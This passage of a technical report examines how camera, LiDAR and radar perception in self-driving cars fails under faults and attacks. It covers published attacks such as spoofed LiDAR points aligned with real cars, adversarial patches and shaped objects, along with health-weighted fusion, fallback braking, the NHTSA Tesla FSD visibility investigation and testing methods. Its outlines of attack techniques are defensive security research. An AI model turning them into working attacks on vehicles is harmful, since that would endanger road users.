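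The paper's headline figure, a 251% rise in distance error under the weakest motion blur, comes from Cam&mmWave, the worst of the three distance models. The same blur raised RC-PDA's error by less than 50%. The table shows results for the RC-PDA version that was more accurate in the camera tests. The paper also reports that this blur cuts detection performance by about 20%, which matches the results for RADIANT but not CRN.

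#### Why the detection scores stopped falling

The eight disturbances were very different, but at their strongest settings, seven of them left RADIANT with a score between 0.270 and 0.272. CRN's scores were all between 0.353 and 0.373. The researchers altered only the images from the front camera, one of six around the car. One explanation is that the front image became useless, so more blur made no difference, while the systems could still find objects to the sides and behind using the other five cameras.

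This is an inference, but results from other models support it. In the LiDAR-camera benchmark, removing the front camera from DETR3D, a camera-only model, lowered its score from 0.349 to 0.258, or 26%. CRN and RADIANT levelled off at almost exactly the same loss. The tests in *CRN* fit less well. Dropping one camera at random reduced the model's score for cars by only 9%, and dropping all six reduced it by 81%. But a random camera usually matters less than the front one, those tests covered only cars, and the model's training had included missing inputs. Blurring all six cameras would settle the question.

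If the explanation is right, the 25% figure makes the models look safer than they are. A vehicle mostly needs to detect what is ahead of it, and the models may have lost nearly all of that ability. The radar doesn't seem to have helped much, since the fusion models lost about as much performance as a camera-only model does when it loses its front camera.

#### Why losing radar points mattered so little

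The camera and radar results are not directly comparable. CRN's baseline score is 0.473 in the camera tests and 0.575 in the radar tests, so the two sets of tests probably used different versions of the model or different data. Some of the small radar effects may be noise, since adding 10% more radar points, all false, slightly raised the scores of both detection models.

CRN's developers had also prepared it for this disturbance by randomly removing radar points and whole radar sweeps from its training data. Removing 70% of the points at random still leaves a few on many vehicles, so it does much less harm than removing all radar data in some directions. In *CRN*'s own tests, the score for cars fell from 0.688 to 0.570 when radar data were missing in half of the directions, and to 0.438 with no radar at all. So the radar does contribute, and an attacker who removed only the points on one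 car could do more harm than the average score indicates.

### Attacks that get past fusion

Adding a second sensor gives strong protection only if the two fail independently. Suppose each gives false readings on one journey in 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both give false readings on one journey in a million. But if a single cause affects both on one journey in 10,000, they fail together about a hundred times as often. Fog can cause false readings in both a camera and a LiDAR because it scatters the light that the camera collects and the pulses that the LiDAR sends. A knock can also affect both sensors if it shifts a mount they share.

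The sensors also share the network that merges their features. If a false camera image corrupts the merged features, the car may miss an object that its LiDAR measured correctly.

The next table compares four attacks on fusion and separates what researchers did with real equipment from what they simulated.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Tested physically | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially shaped object (Cao and colleagues) | An object that both camera and LiDAR observe | LiDAR on a real vehicle; both sensors in a miniature set-up | Tests on recorded scenes; crashes |
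| False LiDAR points behind or in front of a real car (Hallyburton and colleagues) | LiDAR data only | Injecting the points with real hardware | Effect on detection at scale; driving outcomes |
| Patch on a road or object (Cheng and colleagues) | Camera image only | Photographs of a printed patch and real people | Tests on recorded scenes; a driving simulator |
| Matching false object (Khan and Hasan) | Camera and LiDAR data | Nothing | Everything |

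#### Objects that both sensors miss

Cao and colleagues tried to fool the camera and LiDAR at once by altering an object's shape, which affects both the image and the LiDAR points. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit their altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none.

The physical evidence is narrower, partly because the researchers lost access to their test vehicle. Before that, they tested a large altered cube with the vehicle's LiDAR, and the software detected it in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size. They tested camera and LiDAR together only with a small printed cone on a model road. Both sensors failed to detect the cone at 18 of 20 positions.

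This attack leaves the camera intact, so lens care and image checks would not reveal it. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar or sensors that view the object from other positions, but did not test either. Radar may not solve the problem because shape also affects radar reflections. Filtering the sensor data helped somewhat. The best of four filters reduced the attack's success rate to 66%, though an adaptive attacker could probably succeed more often.

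#### False points that fit the picture

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives some of the clearest evidence for and against fusion. Attacks that placed false LiDAR points without regard to the camera generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three fusion algorithms. The camera showed no object where the false points were, so the software usually ignored them.

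They then placed the points in line with a real car, either behind or in front of it. A single camera's image of the car fits either position. The false points could make the software report an object that wasn't there, miss the real car or place it at the wrong distance. In one example, the real car had more than ten times as many LiDAR points as the false cluster, but the software still reported the car at the false position.

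All eight algorithms that Hallyburton and colleagues tested were vulnerable, including five that fused camera and LiDAR data. For most of them, at least one of the many simulated placements of false points worked against almost every car 15 to 60 metres away, though this does not mean that any single attempt would almost always succeed. In the physical test, the researchers moved false points towards and away from a real car, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with both attacker and target moving.

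A second source of distance measurements should expose this kind of attack. Radar would still measure the real car's position, as would a stereo camera pair if the car is close enough for its disparities to be precise. The check works only if the software keeps that measurement separate from the falsified LiDAR data.

#### Spoiling fusion through the camera alone

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could defeat camera-LiDAR fusion without altering the LiDAR data. They attacked six models using patches designed with full knowledge of the software. A patch on a vehicle reduced that vehicle's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. The software ignored objects scoring below 0.3, so it would miss a vehicle with that average score.

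A road patch designed to hide everything nearby worked on only two of the six models. Mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for the most vulnerable model, BEVFusion-PKU, and changed by less than 2% for the four resistant models. These results come from one scene with a stationary car. In another test, a road patch had almost no effect from 10 metres away.

The worst result is surprising because this model performs unusually well when a sensor is missing. Its original paper, *BEVFusion* (2022), describes separate camera and LiDAR streams, which let the model find objects by camera when LiDAR data are absent. With a restricted LiDAR view, the model scored over 15.3% higher in mean average precision than TransFusion. But the same design may also give a false camera image more influence when the LiDAR is working.

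Cheng and colleagues trace the difference mainly to the network that processes the images. Networks that combine neighbouring pixels largely confined the damage to the patched area, while those that relate distant parts of the picture let it spread. When they retrained the other vulnerable model with a more local image network, its sensitive areas became more concentrated on the objects. A more local network could also limit how far the effects of a dirty patch on a lens spread, but they did not test anything placed on a lens.

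In the physical test, which did not use a car, the researchers photographed three people on a closed road, with and without a printed patch, and put the photographs into 30 recorded frames while keeping the original LiDAR data. The patch reduced the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the printed pattern still works when photographed, but the LiDAR and camera never recorded the same people.

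#### A false object in both sensors

The simulated attack in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, by Khan and Hasan, succeeded in 342 of 400 attempts (176 of 200 with false cars and 166 of 200 with false pedestrians). The detector was PointPillars. Khan and Hasan's version attached image features to the LiDAR points, but Hallyburton and colleagues class PointPillars as a LiDAR-only algorithm, so the false points may have been enough on their own. Repeating the test without the false picture would show how much the picture contributed.

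The simulation also assumes that an attacker can deliver both signals within the same fusion cycle, usually tens of milliseconds, and keep them aligned as the car moves.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla has removed radar from its cars and relies on cameras for automated driving, while Waymo combines cameras with radar and LiDAR. The companies disagree mainly about cost and ordinary driving, but their choice of sensors also affects how well each design can withstand interference.

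One argument for using only cameras is that signs, lights and lane markings are designed to be seen, and people drive without measuring distances by laser. Cameras are also cheap, and Cheng and colleagues cite a figure of about 65 dollars for each one on a Tesla. A manufacturer can fit them to every car it sells and collect training data from all of them. Using only cameras also avoids having to calibrate different kinds of sensor against each other. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to select which one to use when they disagree.

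The research on attacks partly supports him. False LiDAR points can't fool a car without LiDAR, and the fusion models that scored zero without LiDAR show that a system can come to depend on a sensor meant to be redundant. A camera-only car also has some redundancy, since several cameras may cover the same area and the software can compare frames over time.

Using several kinds of sensor can help because they depend on different physics. Low sun can dazzle several cameras at once, and all cameras need enough light at night, whereas radar emits its own radio waves. In nuScenes recordings made in rain, *CRN* scored 0.570 with cameras and radar, compared with 0.390 for a similar model without radar. At night, the scores were 0.304 and 0.168. These results show that radar can supply information that the same cameras miss, but they can't be used to judge Tesla's software, which Tesla trains on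 far more driving than these small research models.

The argument for several kinds of sensor is stronger for interference with a lens, because a scratch, sticker or extra lens on a camera does not alter what the radar and LiDAR measure. The disagreement between sensors that Musk treats as a problem is then the best evidence that something is wrong. A car with only one source of distance measurements avoids the conflict but may have no warning that a distance is false. Waymo's choice of sensors therefore protects better against false distances, provided that the software uses the extra measurements as a check. No published experiment appears to have compared the two companies' vehicles under such an attack.

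Radar and LiDAR can't replace everything a camera does. Cao and colleagues note that LiDAR has difficulty capturing surface detail such as colour. LiDAR can locate a traffic light's housing, but neither it nor radar can reliably detect whether the red or green lamp is on. They have the same difficulty with brake lights, indicators and most writing on signs. If its front camera is blinded, a car with LiDAR might still avoid a lorry but have no safe way to decide whether to cross a junction.

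A second camera is the obvious backup for reading a traffic light's colour. It should have its own cover and sit far enough from the first that one scratch, splash or narrow beam of light can't affect both. A radio message from the traffic light could also help, though the car would have to rely on that message. Without either backup, the car has to treat the colour as unknown, however good its other sensors are.

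### Weighting sensors by their health

The weight of 0.9 in the earlier example would do less harm if it fell when the camera became unreliable. Several research models are designed to learn this adjustment. *RAF* (2026) estimates how reliable each pixel is and reduces the influence of unreliable ones before merging camera data with LiDAR and radar. On clear pictures, its reliability estimate stayed high everywhere. When weather spoiled part of a picture, the estimate fell only in that part, so the model could still use the rest.

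Across the tests on K-Radar, a collection of driving recordings, this improved overall detection compared with using LiDAR and radar alone. RAF doesn't yet estimate the health of the LiDAR or radar. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) handles corrupted LiDAR with a learned gate that can give LiDAR features less weight and retain more of the camera's.

Another approach is to simulate sensor faults during training. *CramNet* (2022) describes a camera-radar model trained with one sensor's features randomly blanked out, so that it would not depend on always having both. It performed much better on noisy camera images than the same model trained without the blanking.

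Training on simulated faults can also make a detector perform worse in some conditions. After MVX-Net was trained further on simulated faults of both sensors, its average score under camera faults in the LiDAR-camera benchmark rose from 0.443 to 0.491, but its score with healthy sensors fell from 0.610 to 0.594, and its average under LiDAR faults fell from 0.264 to 0.246. A manufacturer would need to know how often each fault occurs before deciding whether that was an improvement.

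None of these results concerns a deliberate attack on a lens. Rain and random noise visibly degrade a picture, whereas an added lens can produce a clear picture with objects of the wrong size. A reliability estimate trained on weather might give that picture a high score, so the system would still give full weight to the false distance estimated from it.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* therefore proposes combining the sensors' own uncertainty with the disagreement between them. If the camera and radar estimate distances d_c and d_r, with uncertainties σ_c and σ_r, the disagreement is

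e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r).

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose a scratch makes a car 20 metres away appear to be 26 metres away, and the camera's uncertainty is 1.5 metres. If the radar correctly gives 20 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, then e = 6 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 3, a strong sign of trouble. If the scratch also raised the camera's uncertainty to 5.5 metres, e would be only 1, but the high uncertainty would be a reason to give the camera less weight.

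The disagreement alone doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so an attacker could disturb the radar until the system relied less on a working camera. The proposal therefore adds the comparison with earlier frames described above and calculates separate weights for different parts of the scene, so that a local fault doesn't disable the whole camera. If one sensor becomes useless, the system would switch to a model that doesn't need it. The researchers present this as a design for future work and have not tested it.

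### Keeping a separate channel

The evidence is better for having that separate model ready. In *CRN*'s tests, models trained for a single sensor type scored higher for cars than a fusion model that had lost its other input. With all six cameras off, the fusion model scored 0.128, while a model trained to use only radar scored 0.306. With the radar off instead, the fusion model scored 0.438 and a camera-only model 0.494.

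A LiDAR channel could be even more useful. In another CRN comparison, a LiDAR-only model scored 0.739 for cars, slightly higher than the complete camera-radar model at 0.716. A car with LiDAR could therefore run a LiDAR-only obstacle detector alongside its fused model, set up so that the detector can apply the brakes but can't cancel braking. A false camera image might then corrupt the fused result, but it would not hide an obstacle from the separate detector.

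The drawback is more needless braking, because the car reacts when either detector reports an obstacle. If the fused model caused one false stop per 1,000 hours and the LiDAR detector caused ten, the car would make about 11 per 1,000 hours, assuming the false stops seldom coincided. False LiDAR points could also trigger the brake directly, and Cao and colleagues point out that even a successful emergency stop can lead to a rear-end collision.

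Many cars already have a simpler separate channel, an emergency brake that may use radar or ultrasound, but it is not a complete backup. Cao and colleagues cite a 2019 report that such systems in popular cars failed to avoid crashes 60% of the time. A separate channel also needs its own power supply and processor where possible, and it must not get its list of possible obstacles from the camera. Otherwise, a blinded camera could leave the radar or LiDAR detector with nothing to check.

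## Warning the driver, dropping a camera and stopping

Detecting a bad camera only helps if the vehicle responds. It can wash the camera and check it again, ignore it, slow down, hand over to a driver, or stop. Any of these can cause a crash if done at the wrong moment, and the right choice depends heavily on whether someone is in the driver's seat.

### Five responses to a suspect camera

| Response | Safe when | With a driver | Without a driver |
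|---|---|---|---|
| Wash and recheck | The car is standing still, or something else covers the view | The driver watches the road meanwhile | Other sensors have to cover the view |
| Ignore the camera | Other sensors supply what the car needs | The driver can fill some gaps, such as reading a traffic light | Only for tasks that the remaining sensors can do |
| Slow down | Following traffic has room to react | Gives the driver more time | Gives the car time to find a place to stop |
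| Hand over | The driver is alert and has enough time | The usual fallback | Not available within seconds |
| Stop | The car can get out of traffic first | Needed if the driver doesn't respond | The final fallback |

Washing is easy to try, but water covers the lens during the wash. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 60 metres during a wash with one second of water and one second of air, as in the LiDAR-window tests described earlier, and another 60 during a second wash. If the alarm persists after that, the cause probably isn't loose dirt, and the car should try something else.

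Whether a car can ignore a camera depends on what the camera does. A car that loses a side camera can stop changing lanes. Losing the front camera is more serious, since neither radar nor LiDAR can tell a red light from a green one. The car might also drop the wrong camera, because the comparison methods can flag a healthy sensor as faulty when several others are under attack. If the car can't identify the bad sensor, slowing down is safer than guessing.

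A handover works best when the driver can see what the camera can't. The driver usually can during an on-lens attack, because a sticker on the camera doesn't block the driver's view. Fog and low sun impair both the driver and the camera, and a laser aimed at a windscreen camera might also dazzle the driver.

Stopping is easiest before the journey starts, when the vehicle can stay parked. A slow warehouse robot can usually stop wherever it is. A drone may rely on its cameras to hover in place, so stopping in mid-air isn't necessarily safe. A robotaxi is safer stopping at the roadside than in the middle lane of a motorway.

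The car also needs a rule for when to start using the camera again. If it used the camera as soon as the picture cleared, someone with a flickering lamp could make the car brake and accelerate repeatedly. A designer could require half a second of bad pictures before dropping a camera but 30 seconds of good ones before restoring it. But a car driving through alternating sun and shade might then go without the camera for much of the journey.

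### How far a car travels before anyone brakes

Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s when its front camera fails. The software takes 1 second to detect the failure and 0.5 seconds to issue a warning, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand and brake. The car covers 30 + 15 + 75 = 120 metres in those 4 seconds. At a deceleration of a = 6 m/s², it needs another

v² / (2 × a) = 30² / 12 = 75 metres

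to stop, which makes 195 metres in all. The three times and the deceleration are assumptions, and a driver looking at a phone could take much longer than 2.5 seconds. Each extra second costs 30 metres.

The next table repeats the calculation at lower speeds and compares the results with those for a car that brakes automatically as soon as it detects the failure.

| Speed | Travelled before the driver brakes | Braking distance | Total with a driver | Total if the car brakes by itself |
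|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 120 m | 75 m | 195 m | 105 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 80 m | 33 m | 113 m | 53 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 40 m | 8 m | 48 m | 18 m |

Suppose the last good picture showed 100 metres of clear road. The car can stop within that distance from up to 65 km/h if it has to wait for the driver, or from up to 105 km/h if it brakes by itself. If a wet road halved the deceleration, the braking distance from 30 m/s would double, and the total stopping distance, including the wait for the driver, would be 270 metres.

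The car could slow gently while it waits for the driver. If it starts to decelerate at 2 m/s² once it detects the failure, it will have slowed to 24 m/s when the driver takes over, and the total stopping distance falls from 195 to 159 metres. Following drivers can react to gentle slowing much more easily than to an emergency stop, and braking hard at every alarm would risk rear-end collisions.

A late warning can be almost useless. If the warning sounds 100 metres from a stationary lorry, the driver has only 25 metres left to brake after reacting, and the car hits the lorry at about 88 km/h. If it sounded at 150 metres, the car would stop just in time. At 75 metres or less, the driver wouldn't brake at all before the impact.

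### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

The most complete public evidence on how such warnings work on the road comes from an investigation of Tesla by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The investigation covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone. Drivers using the supervised version sold to the public must be ready to take over at any moment. The investigation concerns natural glare, fog and dust, with no suggestion of an attack.

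NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD switched on. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

The pedestrian, a 71-year-old woman, had got out to help direct traffic after an accident on an Arizona highway in November 2023, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). A Model Y hit her at high speed while sun glare was affecting visibility. Tesla settled a lawsuit over her death in June 2026 on undisclosed terms.

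On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one, and planned to examine six more incidents. It had also narrowed its investigation from whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility, its question in 2024, to an alleged defect in Tesla's degradation detection system and the warnings it gives the driver.

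NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD gave no warning or warned too late for the driver to respond. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

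If a car is tracking a vehicle 40 metres ahead and suddenly stops detecting it, the car could treat that as a reason to slow down, even if the camera image still looks acceptable. This wouldn't help with a vehicle the car had never detected.

Tesla built the degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't necessarily mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

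Nine crashes can't show how often the warnings fail, because a timely warning that prevents a crash doesn't produce a crash report, so the reports mostly cover failures. The count may also be missing some crashes, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently. The investigation does show that the warnings can fail in ordinary conditions, on cars that people drive every day.

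This suggests that a scratched cover may be hard to detect, because its streak looks much like glare. A laser that suddenly whitens the whole picture should be easier to detect, but the published findings include no test of this.

#### What NHTSA wants to know

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. Several of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), ask for the quantities in the time budget above. For each type of poor visibility that makes FSD hand over control, Tesla has to give four intervals:

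- from the moment the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged;
- from first detection until it warns the driver;
- from the warning until it disengages.

Too short an interval between the warning and disengagement could be as dangerous as a slow detector. If FSD disengaged 1 second after the warning and the driver needed 2.5 seconds to take over, nobody would control the car for 1.5 seconds, or 45 metres at 30 m/s. NHTSA therefore also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before it disengages. Another question is which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

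NHTSA also asks about Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. Drivers have to be looking at the screen to notice a silent alert. If a driver glanced at it every 10 seconds, the alert would go unseen for 5 seconds on average, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 150 metres. Tesla's reasons aren't public, but it may have made the change because frequent false alarms annoy drivers and teach them to ignore the sound. NHTSA has asked for counts of correct and false detections and any studies behind the decision.

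The letter also requires Tesla to list changes it made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and to say whether those changes made the system miss more real cases.

NHTSA also asks about "direct photon-counting". According to the summary that closed the preliminary stage, Tesla presented this in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. If so, it could recover detail that processing throws away, but it couldn't recover detail in a saturated pixel or remove light that a scratch had scattered across the image. NHTSA wants test results, a list of the cars that have the feature and Tesla's view on whether it would have helped in each crash, and asks whether Tesla changed the warning thresholds because of it. A manufacturer that believed it had solved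 glare might set the system to warn less often.

In Request 4, NHTSA asks for the messages, tests and reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that Tesla had given it during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA thinks the document bears on changes to the degradation detection system and on Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The document isn't public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that it almost certainly contains evidence that radar catches hazards cameras miss, but has little more to go on than the document's name.

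#### How alert the driver is

The 2.5 seconds in the time budget are for a driver who is paying attention. Tesla has repeatedly said that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to Daily Journal's *US to probe Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ system after pedestrian killed*. But NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's reply to someone who asked about texting while using FSD ("Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes") and a Tesla post claiming that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions.

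In separate correspondence, NHTSA raised the concern that a Tesla feature could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD and rely on it too much. A drowsy driver is a poor fallback when a camera fails, however quickly the software gives a warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research on how fast drivers react when they have to intervene. That research would be a better basis for the time budget than an assumed figure.

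#### The state of the case in December 2026

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon-counting and "Radar Saves Us". Answers to the questions about detection intervals and the silent alert were still due in August. The public record does not make clear whether Tesla met either deadline or what it replied.

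Even a full reply might not become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) concerns an earlier answer that Tesla wanted to keep entirely confidential, so no public version exists. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asks for similar protection for data on eight incidents.

The investigation appeared to be still open on 5 December 2026, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首* (试驾备忘录, 2026) described it as current and mentioned no recall. This is weak evidence, since the article carries a notice that AI generated it from public information. But an open investigation would fit the usual timetable, because NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. That would mean by about September 2027, after which NHTSA can close the case or seek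 a recall.

### Forcing a car to stop

A fallback that stops the car also gives attackers a way to stop it. They may only have to cover or dazzle a camera, which is easier than making a robotaxi misjudge a distance, since that takes preparation and luck. The better the car is at detecting camera problems, the more reliably this attack works. People already immobilise robotaxis with traffic cones, which takes no technical skill, though the cones don't necessarily work by blocking a sensor.

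Needless braking isn't always very dangerous. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). But those cases didn't involve an attacker, who could choose to make a car brake on a blind bend, at a level crossing or on a street where accomplices are waiting for the passenger.

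A stopped car can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to keep driverless vehicles out of the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. A car that stops in a narrow street when it loses a camera could block an ambulance.

#### Many stops at once

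Remote staff can be overwhelmed when many robotaxis need help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars are designed to send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross a junction during a blackout. The staff received more requests than they could handle, so they answered late, and cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of junctions. This account comes from Tesla (2026), a competitor arguing its own case before a regulator, but it cites Waymo's admission about the number of requests.

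No one attacked the cars, and dazzling a whole fleet would take far more effort than dazzling one car. The weakness still matters for camera defences if every suspect camera triggers a call for help. Suppose 20 assistants can each handle 30 requests an hour, or 600 in total, and 900 arrive in one hour. 300 cars are still waiting when the hour ends, and clearing them takes another 30 minutes even if no new requests come in.

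False alarms also take up the assistants' time. If each car in a fleet of 500 drives 15 hours a day and has one false alarm every 100 hours, the fleet produces 75 a day. The assistants could easily handle these if the alarms were spread out, but low sun on a clear evening might cause many of them within the same half hour. Cars therefore need to be able to reach a safe place without waiting for permission.

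#### Making forced stops less useful

A designer can take the place into account when setting the threshold for a stop. Let p be the probability that the camera really is giving a dangerously false picture, H_c the expected harm from driving on if it is, and H_s the expected harm from stopping. If driving on with a good camera does no harm, stopping is the better choice when

p × H_c > H_s, or p > H_s / H_c.

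On an invented scale, driving on with a bad camera has an expected harm of 100, stopping on a hard shoulder 1 and stopping in a fast lane 20. If p is the probability that the camera is bad, the car should pull onto the shoulder when p is above 1%, but stop in the lane only when p is above 20%. Between 1% and 20%, a car with no shoulder available should slow down and keep looking for a safer place to stop, using whatever sensors still work. An attacker can still interrupt the journey, but has less control over where the car stops.

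However, an attacker who wants the car to keep going can exploit a high threshold. On a motorway without a shoulder, a car that tolerates a 20% chance of a bad camera might carry on with a false distance estimate. Slowing down early helps against both kinds of attacker, because it shortens the stopping distance if the camera is wrong and makes a later stop less abrupt if the alarm was false.

A robotaxi operator can also look for patterns across its fleet. If three cars lose the cameras on the same side at one corner within an hour, the cause is probably something at that corner, such as a lamp or someone throwing mud. The operator could route other cars around the corner and save the images from just before each alarm for the police. A private car can't make that comparison, but its driver can look out of the window for the cause.

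## Testing the defence before relying on it

A camera defence can do well in its developers' tests and still fail on the road, especially if they tested it only in clear weather against attackers who didn't know about it. The procedure below starts with cheap tests on recordings and ends with tests on a moving vehicle. It combines good practice from published experiments with remedies for gaps that reviewers have found.

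1. State what the attacker can touch, for how long, and whether they stay during the attack.
2. Record healthy sensors in every kind of weather and light in which the vehicle will drive, and use some of those recordings to set the alarm threshold.
3. Disturb one sensor at a time, then several together.
4. Repeat the most damaging cases with real covers, lamps and cameras, first on a parked vehicle and then on a closed track.
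5. Give the testers full details of the defence and let them redesign their attacks to get past it.
6. Measure what the vehicle does, with the defence on and off.

The attacker's access determines which tests are worth running. For a robotaxi that parks on the street, testers should assume that a stranger can spend a minute alone with the front camera lens. Stating the assumed access also makes clear how far the results apply, since a defence that passes every test with a lamp may still fail against a sticker on the lens.

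The healthy recordings should include wet, dusty and slightly worn covers, because many vehicles drive with them. Testers should set the threshold and measure the false-alarm rate on separate drives, to avoid the kind of leakage found in the WoodScape pictures.

Disturbing a single sensor shows whether the defence identifies the right one. Disturbing two shows what happens when the defence's assumptions fail, for example whether it disables a healthy third camera. The tests should also vary the timing, covering a sticker already on the lens when the vehicle starts, a laser that comes on suddenly, and a coating that wears away over months.

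### Paired cameras and controls

Even without interference, a camera's distance estimates vary with the light, the target and the software. To separate the attack's effect from this variation, testers can mount two cameras side by side, disturb one and record the same scene with both. The table lists four useful recordings for a scratched cover.

| Covers | Bright light in view | What the comparison measures |
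|---|---|---|
| Both clean | Yes | How much the cameras differ anyway |
| One with the planned scratch, one clean | Yes | That difference plus the scratch's effect |
| One with the planned scratch, one clean | No | Whether the cover has an effect without its trigger |
| One with a random scratch, one clean | Yes | How much ordinary damage would do |

The recording without a bright light is a no-trigger control. If the error remains when the light is off, the light didn't cause it. He and colleagues made the first three comparisons with real covers and tested random scratches in simulation. They also measured how much the clean camera's estimates fluctuated from frame to frame in each two-metre band of distance. A shift no larger than the normal fluctuation at that distance is weak evidence of an effect.

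The testers could not remove the constant difference between their two cameras at night. Swapping the covers between the cameras and repeating the drive might remove it. Suppose the upper camera always gives distances 5 percentage points shorter than the lower camera does, and the scratch adds 15 points. The measured shift is then 10 points with the scratched cover on the upper camera and 20 points with it on the lower one, and the average is the correct 15. This works only if the scratch has the same effect in both positions. Testers would have to check that, because the angle of the light matters.

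Paired cameras are also useful for testing a detector. With both cameras in the same weather, alarms from the disturbed camera count as detections and alarms from the clean one count as false alarms. If a detector flags 40% of the disturbed frames during a sunset but also 35% of the clean ones, it is mostly reacting to the sun.

Testers should count lost objects separately from distance errors, because an average distance error leaves out the frames in which the software no longer detects the object.

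### False alarms per hour

At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, a 1% false-alarm rate means 360 false alarms an hour. Suppose the vehicle warns the driver only after three alarms in a row. If errors are independent, the number of false warnings is

36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 an hour,

or about one every 28 hours. The price is a delay of 0.2 seconds, the time between the first alarm and the third. Even at this low rate, 500 robotaxis that each drive 15 hours a day would produce 270 false warnings a day.

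Fog and low sun last much longer than three checks, so errors are not independent. Suppose the overall false-alarm rate is still 1%, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. An average run then lasts ten checks, and the 360 false alarms an hour form 36 runs. Each run has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of reaching three checks, so the vehicle gives about 29 false warnings an hour, about 800 times as many as if errors were independent.

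A detector that raises no alarms for 49.5 hours and then raises a false one at every check during half an hour of low sun has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Requiring three alarms in a row before issuing a warning would barely reduce that rate. Testers should therefore report the number of warnings per hour and how long each lasts, separately for each kind of weather and light.

Showing that false warnings are rare takes many hours of driving. If false warnings occur independently at a rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle gives fewer than one false warning per 100 hours, testers need about 300 hours without any. If the claim is about fog, they need 300 hours of driving in fog, preferably on many different days.

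A detector that catches all 30 attacks in a track test could still miss almost 10% of attacks of that kind, because a detector with a 10% miss rate would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time.

### Occluded nuScenes and synthetic dirt

Testers often add dirt to camera pictures in software because they can't wait for it to land on the lens in every scene they want to test. Occluded nuScenes, released in October 2025 and presented by Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) in *Descriptor*, adds four kinds of disturbance to the pictures from all six cameras in nuScenes. The table shows how much each disturbance changed the pictures, measured as the average drop in structural similarity, an index that is 1 for identical pictures.

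| Disturbance | What the software does | Severity settings | Drop in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | Adds patches, stronger over bright areas | Opacity 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 |
| Water | Blurs the picture in one direction and adds droplets | Opacity 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45 |
| Scratches | Lays an image of scratches over the picture | Mixed patterns | 0.34 |
| Haze | Blurs areas marked as dirty in WoodScape | Four sizes of blur | 0.074 |

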